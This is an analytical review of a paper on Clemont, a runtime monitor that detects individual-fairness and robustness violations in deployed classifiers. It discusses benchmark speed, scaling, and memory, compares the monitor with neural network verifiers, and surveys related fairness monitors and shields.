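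The violation rate also depends on the order of the records. Suppose a lender approves 100 similar applicants and refuses one who is close to all of them. The monitor raises one alarm if the refused applicant comes last, but 100 if that applicant comes first, one for each approval. Longer runs also tend to have higher rates, because each new person has more predecessors to conflict with. The rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare two models on the same records in the same order, but not to compare results on German with results on Adult. The share of close pairs that received different decisions would not depend on the order, but the paper does not report it.

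Gupta and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the flagged pairs. They write that their monitors always output correct answers by design, which is true in the sense that every reported pair meets the specification. The experiments do not measure how many of these pairs involve an unfair decision.

### Speed on the benchmarks

Gupta and colleagues measured the average processing time per input for brute force, for a k-d tree and for one other method in each group of tasks. The times below are in milliseconds.

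| Task | Inputs | Features | Brute force | k-d tree | Further method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | BDD: 0.74 |
| Adult | 48,800 | 15 | 0.69 | 1.21 | BDD: 5.38 |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 18 | 0.31 | 0.49 | BDD: 4.50 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20,000 | 3,100 | 3.71 | 6.09 | k-d tree, 16 threads: 1.87 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 20,000 | 3,100 | 5.47 | 32.04 | k-d tree, 16 threads: 9.73 |
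| ImageNet, adversarial | 10,000 | 150,500 | 260 | 7,730 | k-d tree, 16 threads: 620 |
| CIFAR-10, semantic | 20,000 | 384 | 2.36 | 83.75 | SNN: 12.75 |
| CIFAR-100, semantic | 20,000 | 384 | 4.53 | 59.26 | SNN: 37.80 |
| ImageNet, semantic | 10,000 | 384 | 32.78 | 200 | SNN: 60.25 |

Brute force is fastest in seven of the nine tasks. On CIFAR-10, the k-d tree split across 16 threads takes half as long as brute force, and on German the ordinary k-d tree is faster by a negligible 0.01 ms. The paper's claim that brute force "outperforms all other approaches in every category" is therefore nearly right.

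This result does not fit well with two earlier statements in the paper, that brute-force monitoring, which Albarghouthi and Vinitsky proposed for individual fairness in 2019, does "not suffice in many benchmarks", and that the BDD method in many cases outperforms existing methods with periodic re-indexing. On the three fairness data sets, the BDD monitor is slower than both brute force and the k-d tree. It takes nearly eight times as long as brute force on Adult and more than fourteen times as long on COMPAS. Even so, 5.38 ms per decision would be fast enough for almost any lender.

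Comparisons between rows are less reliable. The two adversarial CIFAR tasks have the same number of images and features, yet the k-d tree takes five times as long on CIFAR-100. Semantic monitoring uses half as many images on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, with embeddings of the same length, but brute force takes fourteen times as long on ImageNet. The searches alone cannot account for these differences. Gupta and colleagues ran different parts of the experiments on different machines, and they do not say whether the semantic times include computing the embedding, which could take longer for larger images.

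### Longer runs and more features

The benchmark runs are short, which favours brute force. Brute force takes 0.31 ms per decision on both German and COMPAS despite their different sizes, so about 0.3 ms is probably fixed overhead. On Adult, it spends about another 0.4 ms searching an average history of 24,400 records. At that rate, it would match the BDD monitor's average of 5.38 ms when the history reached roughly 300,000 records. The actual point where they match would come later, because the BDD monitor also slows down as its history grows.

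Gupta and colleagues tested long runs on HIGGS, a physics data set with 10.5 million entries. They gave each entry a synthetic output and ran the monitors over the whole sequence, using 12 and 24 features and ε values of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The BDD monitors were fastest with few features and large ε, and in those settings they outperformed k-d trees using the same L∞ distance. The k-d trees did very well with L2 distance. SNN and the simplest method, brute force, performed "reasonably well" throughout, even over 10 million decisions.

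Increasing ε did not affect the BDD monitors consistently, because a larger ε shrinks the diagram but produces more false matches. The largest ε in the HIGGS test was 0.05, much smaller than the 0.16 in the fairness tasks. The test therefore supports using BDDs for long runs with about a dozen features and a fairly strict threshold, but it does not show that they would beat brute force on a long stream of loan decisions with ε at 0.16.

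The second test varied the number of features. Gupta and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet images, attached synthetic decisions, and sampled random pixels to obtain inputs of different sizes. They timed 10,000 inputs after loading a history of 100,000. The BDD monitors were the slowest as the number of features grew, while k-d trees and SNN ran at roughly the same speed.

They then timed BDDs and k-d trees with the features split across 1, 16 and 96 threads. Splitting made high-dimensional monitoring much more practical, but too many threads slowed the monitor down, especially with BDDs. These runs started from an empty history, so they tested parallel search over at most 10,000 stored inputs. On the adversarial ImageNet benchmark, for example, 16 threads cut the k-d tree's time from 7.73 seconds per image to 0.62, but brute force took only 0.26 seconds.

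### The claim of scale

Gupta and colleagues say that Clemont detects violations within a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, for models with more than 350 million parameters and 150,500 input dimensions. The parameter count and the input size come from different experiments. The model with 366 million parameters classifies CIFAR-10 images, which have about 3,100 features. The inputs with 150,500 features are ImageNet images, which were classified by models with 26 million and 198 million parameters.

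The number of parameters in a model also doesn't affect how long a black-box monitor's search takes. This is an advantage over verification tools, which have to analyse the network itself, but it follows from the monitor's design and needed no experiment. The number of input dimensions does matter, because it affects the time each comparison takes and the memory each stored decision uses.

An 8 GB laptop was enough for every task except those on ImageNet. Most of these tasks need a few hundred megabytes of memory, and the adversarial CIFAR tasks need two to three gigabytes. Adversarial monitoring on ImageNet took 64 GB for 10,000 images with brute force, and Gupta and colleagues moved it to a machine with 256 GB. At 0.26 seconds per image, the run takes about 43 minutes. With an unsplit k-d tree, it takes more than 21 hours.

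Memory use and search time both grow with the length of the run. At 6.4 MB per image, the 256 GB machine would be full after about 40,000 images, and a million images would need 6.4 terabytes. The average search time of 0.26 seconds is taken over a run in which the history grows from zero to 10,000 images. If search time is proportional to the size of the history, a single search would take one second at about 19,000 images, and a service that receives an image every second would fall behind from then on.

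Storing inputs more compactly could reduce memory use. An ImageNet input of 150,500 values takes up about 0.6 MB at four bytes per value, a tenth of what Clemont used. One byte per value is enough for ordinary image files and would reduce this to about 0.15 MB, so a million images would fit in 150 GB, though the search would be no faster. The user could also delete old images to limit both memory and time, but the monitor would then miss any violation that involves a deleted image.

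## How monitoring complements verification before deployment

The amount of computation Clemont needs depends on the number and size of the decisions the monitor has stored. Offline verification proves before deployment that a model satisfies a property for every input in a stated range, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the model. Gupta and colleagues intend monitoring to complement verification and robust training. Their experiments support this, since most of the robustly trained models still produced violations.

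### How offline verifiers work

A verification problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For local robustness, the property might be that every image within ε of a given photograph gets the same label as the photograph. The verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists.

The search is hard because neurons switch on and off. In many networks each neuron is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If every neuron's state were fixed, only linear arithmetic would remain, but k undecided neurons have up to 2^k combinations of states. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that avoid trying them all by using three main techniques, often in combination.

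In constraint solving, the solver assumes that certain neurons are on or off and checks whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it records the assumptions that ruled one out and skips every other combination that contains them. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, works this way.

Abstract interpretation calculates ranges of possible values. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network computes ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x). Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the sum cannot exceed 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two neurons are never both active. The estimate is safe because it includes every possible output, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.15. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, uses shapes called zonotopes, which give tighter estimates because they record how values depend on each other.

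Branch-and-bound splits the problem when the ranges are too loose. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0.5, one neuron is off in each half, the maximum falls to 0.1 and the proof succeeds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines such splits with fast range calculations on graphics processors. But each split adds cases, and on a difficult problem the verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer.

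### Verifiers and monitors compared

| | Offline verifier | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input in the stated range, including inputs that nobody will ever submit | The pairs of inputs that occurred in the run |
| Access to the model | Its structure and weights | Its inputs and outputs |
| Main driver of cost | The number of undecided neurons, which grows with the network and the range | The number of stored decisions and of features |
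| What a result proves | A proof covers all future use within the range; a counterexample disproves the property; a timeout proves nothing | An alarm disproves global robustness; silence covers only this run |

The choice between verification and monitoring often depends on access to the model's weights. A lender that buys its classifier from a supplier and never sees the weights can still run a monitor. The choice also depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. A verifier can easily describe a range such as "every pixel within 8/255", but semantic robustness uses distances in an embedding, so the verifier would have to analyse the embedding model as well as the classifier.

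The time limits in VNN-COMP give an idea of how long verification can take. The competition allows up to six hours per benchmark, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. At that limit, checking 10,000 photographs one at a time could take 25 days, whereas Clemont needed a few milliseconds for each small image. However, the verifier covers every possible small alteration of each photograph, while the monitor covers only those that somebody submits.

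### Do verifiers fail beyond 1,000 neurons?

Gupta and colleagues write that verifiers "usually fail for networks with more than 1000 neurons", citing work from 2020 to 2023. This figure is out of date for local robustness. The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and more than 13 million neurons, and at least four of the seven ranked tools entered it.

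A tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and a large network can be easy to verify if the input range is so small that most neurons cannot switch. Size also still seems to be a problem. The team behind NNV, another competitor, added a statistical method because it works better on large networks, although it gives only probabilistic guarantees. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026, and that competition's results should give a more current picture.

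Global robustness and individual fairness are harder to verify than local robustness. Both inputs in a pair can vary, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. It also has to cover the whole input space, over which far more neurons can switch. The CertiFair networks that Gupta and colleagues monitored have only 700 to 1,500 parameters, and therefore far fewer than 1,000 neurons. The figure of 1,000 neurons is still plausible as a rough guide for global properties. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues say in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* that offline verification of group fairness is also often out of reach for realistic systems.

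### What an alarm proves

Every run of a globally robust classifier is robust (Theorem 3.3 of the KDD paper), because global robustness covers every pair that could occur in a run. A single alarm therefore shows that the classifier is not globally robust.

A classifier may not be globally robust even if the monitor reports no violations. To prove this, Gupta and colleagues take a run without violations and choose two inputs within ε of each other that did not occur in it. They then define a second classifier that agrees with the original everywhere except on these two inputs, to which it gives conflicting outputs. The second classifier would have produced the same run but is not globally robust, so a monitor that observes only the run cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

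The theorem assumes infinitely many possible inputs, but the proof also requires a pair of close inputs that the run has not used. If the inputs are whole numbers and ε is 0.5, no two different inputs are close, so every classifier is globally robust. With continuous features, an unused close pair always exists.

The theorem also assumes that the classifier does not change during the run. If the lender retrains it after approving A and before refusing C, the conflict may come from the update and proves nothing about either version. The monitor's operator should therefore store a version number with each decision.

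### Why some violations are unavoidable

An alarm disproves global robustness, but it does not show that a better classifier would have avoided the conflict. In the loan example, the classifier approved A (0.40, 0.55, 0.20) and refused C (0.50, 0.45, 0.30). They are 0.10 apart, so a monitor with ε = 0.05 does not compare them. Suppose a new applicant, M, is halfway between them at (0.45, 0.50, 0.25), 0.05 from each. Approving M would conflict with C's refusal, and refusing M would conflict with A's approval, so the classifier cannot satisfy global robustness once it has given A and C different labels.

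A smaller ε does not help, because A and C can still be linked through more applicants like M. The same holds for any two inputs with different labels if an unbroken path of possible inputs connects them.

A classifier can still be globally robust in three ways. It can give everyone the same label, which makes it useless. The two labels can lie on opposite sides of a gap in the input space, such as the gap between two occupations. Or the lender can add a third outcome, "refer to a loan officer", for everyone near the boundary, which gives loan officers more work. Suppose the output distance is 0.5 between a referral and either of the other outcomes, and 1 between approval and refusal. With δ = 0.6, the classifier is globally robust if the band of referrals is wide enough to keep every approval more than ε from every refusal.

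Conflicting pairs must therefore exist for an ordinary classifier with two labels, but the monitor raises an alarm only if both members of a pair apply. This becomes more likely as more people fall near the cut-off. Reviewers can expect some alarms that result only from having a cut-off. Conflicts between people with scores far from the cut-off deserve more attention.

### Combining training, verification, monitoring and review

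These results suggest an order of work. The developer first trains the classifier for robustness or fairness, which leaves fewer violations for the monitor to find, and then verifies what is feasible. This may be a global property for a small fairness model, or local robustness around selected images for a large image classifier. After deployment, the monitor checks the actual decisions, and its operator sends the witness sets to people who can investigate them.

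Verification can also continue after deployment and reduce the monitor's work. If a verifier proves that every input within ε of applicant A gets the same label as A, no future applicant can conflict with A. The operator can then delete A from the monitor's history without missing violations, provided that the verifier and the monitor use the same distance and ε and the classifier does not change. A lender could run the verifier overnight and keep only the decisions that the verifier failed to certify. Many of these would lie near the classifier's decision boundary, where a certificate is impossible.

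*Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the review itself with an invented example from university admissions. An official called Unica oversees a system that scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme, and a monitor flags three of them. One, Alexa, has a low score, while a nearly identical record has a much higher one. The only difference is that Alexa's university is one place higher in an official ranking. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. The monitor detected only the conflicting scores, and Unica had to find what might explain them.

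Baum and colleagues recommend handling alarms individually if there are few. If there are many, or if they form a worrying pattern, the operator should inform the developer and stop using the system until the cause is clear. They connect this advice to the EU's AI Act, which calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

### Limits of the monitor

The monitor can detect unfair treatment only if a second, similar person gets a different decision. If the lender's classifier wrongly refuses C and nobody similar ever applies, the monitor raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm if the classifier wrongly refuses everyone like C, because those decisions agree.

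The monitor checks each decision against earlier ones, so it cannot check the first applicant of each kind. The operator can reduce this problem by running the classifier on old applications before deployment and loading the results into the monitor's history. A later alarm can also help the earlier applicant, because the witness set identifies the earlier decision and the lender can reopen it, though this may be too late if the applicant needed the loan at the time.

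An alarm also does not identify which decision was wrong, and the mistake may be the more favorable one. In another of Unica's cases, John has an average score, and a similar record has a much lower one. Unica looks at John's test result of 13% and concludes that the system scored him too highly. Counting the members of the witness set does not settle which decision was wrong either, because a classifier can make the same mistake many times.

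Privacy is a more lasting problem because the monitor must store the features of everyone it may later use in a comparison. Gupta and colleagues do not discuss how to protect these records. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues present a tool for monitoring group fairness. They acknowledge that such monitoring often relies on sensitive personal data and leave formal privacy guarantees to future work.

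An operator can reduce the exposure by keeping names in a separate file, dropping features that neither the distance calculation nor the reviewer uses, and deleting certified decisions. Applicants may also ask the lender to delete other records, but the monitor can then miss conflicts. The witness set also creates a risk, because a lender that shows C the evidence for the alarm reveals A's income and debt. Reviewers may therefore need to see records that applicants should not.

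### Other ways to find conflicts at run time

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky built an earlier monitor for individual fairness in *Fairness-Aware Programming* (2019). A programmer writes a fairness rule above a Python decision function, for example that two similar people should get different outcomes less than 5% of the time. The monitor stores past decisions and compares each new one with all of them, as Clemont does in brute-force mode. It estimates how often similar people get different outcomes, rather than reporting each conflict, and stops the decision function once there is enough confidence that the rate exceeds the limit.

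In their test on an income classifier, two people counted as similar if their education levels differed by at most two. About 45% of similar pairs got different outcomes, and the program needed around 5,000 decisions to establish that the rate was above 5%. Clemont would have reported its first conflict far sooner, because it needs only one such pair. But a limit on the rate allows for unavoidable conflicts near the boundary between outcomes, while Clemont leaves the reviewer to judge them. Comparing a new decision with the list took about 0.015 seconds with 10,000 stored decisions and 0.6 seconds with a million.

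Their statistics also show how much can be concluded when a monitor finds no conflict, if applicants are independent draws from a stable population. When 10,000 decisions contain no conflict, the inequality they use implies, with 95% confidence, that less than 2.8% of all pairs in the population are both similar and treated differently. This is weak evidence of fairness if similar people are rare, because if only 1% of pairs are similar, the rate cannot exceed 1% however the system treats them.

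Baum and colleagues instead compare each real applicant with invented ones. Their fairness score for a pair is the largest difference in outputs that the rule allows, minus the actual difference, so a negative score is a violation. The search starts from the applicant's own record, alters it and runs the system on the altered version. It continues from that version if the fairness score falls, and occasionally even if the score rises, so that it does not get stuck. When time runs out, the monitor returns the invented record with the lowest score.

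A monitor that queries the system directly avoids several of Clemont's limits. It needs no history, so it raises fewer privacy questions, and it can check the first applicant of a kind. Baum and colleagues argue that comparing real applicants is not enough, because the person needed for the comparison may never apply. However, the monitor must be able to query the system many times for every decision. It can also miss violations, and they warn against presenting a search that finds none as proof of fairness.

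Baum and colleagues search for failures of local robustness around each real applicant, whereas Gupta and colleagues count only conflicts between real people. With two labels and a fixed ε, a thorough search would flag everyone within ε of the decision boundary, even if the classifier were as good as possible. Baum and colleagues' approach therefore suits systems that output scores, like the one in the admissions example, better than systems that only approve or refuse.

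Gupta and colleagues call the 2019 monitor "the only known work on monitoring individual fairness". This claim is too strong, because *Taming the AI Monster* appeared a year before their paper and also presents a runtime monitor for individual fairness. The claim is more defensible if limited to monitors that compare real decisions with each other. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another method, prediction sensitivity, which Krystal Maughan, Ivoline Ngong and Joseph Near developed to audit an individual notion of fairness in deployed classifiers.

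### Group-fairness monitors and shields

Monitors for group fairness avoid the storage problem. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) describes one that stores only a running average and updates it after each decision. A monitor needs four counters to compare the approval rates of men and women, one each for the applications and approvals in each group. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), which Mallik co-wrote, describes a monitor that estimates the underlying probabilities. After each observation, it gives a range for the true value at a stated confidence level, and the range narrows as the run gets longer. Each update took less than a millisecond.

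An operator who cares about both group and individual fairness needs these monitors as well as Clemont, because a classifier can satisfy one kind of fairness and violate the other. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would approve men and women at about the same rate, but would treat many similar people differently. Conversely, if women in the data have lower incomes on average, a classifier can treat similar people alike and still approve women at a lower rate.

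All these monitors leave individual decisions as they are, whereas a shield changes them. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) starts with a simple case in which a website chooses between the adverts of two companies that have paid the same amount. Company A's share should stay between 40% and 60%. A naive shield reverses a choice only when it would take the share outside this range. For example, if A has had 40 of the first 100 adverts and the website chooses B next, A's share would fall to 39.6%, so the shield shows A's advert instead.

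An energy shield intervenes earlier and more gently. It reverses only choices that would push the share further from the target, with a probability that rises with the imbalance. If the probability is 3(s − 0.5)², where s is A's share so far, the shield reverses 3% of such choices at a share of 60% and 27% at 80%. With a suitable probability function, the share stays within the tolerated range with high probability after an initial period, and settles at the target in the long run.

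This works for group fairness because any suitable decision can correct an average. In lending, the same method could create individual unfairness, since the shield might reverse the decision for one of two similar applicants but not the other. A shield that enforced individual fairness would have a different problem with applicant M, who is close to both A, who was approved, and C, who was refused. Either decision on M would conflict with one of the earlier ones, so a person would have to reconsider A's approval or C's refusal.
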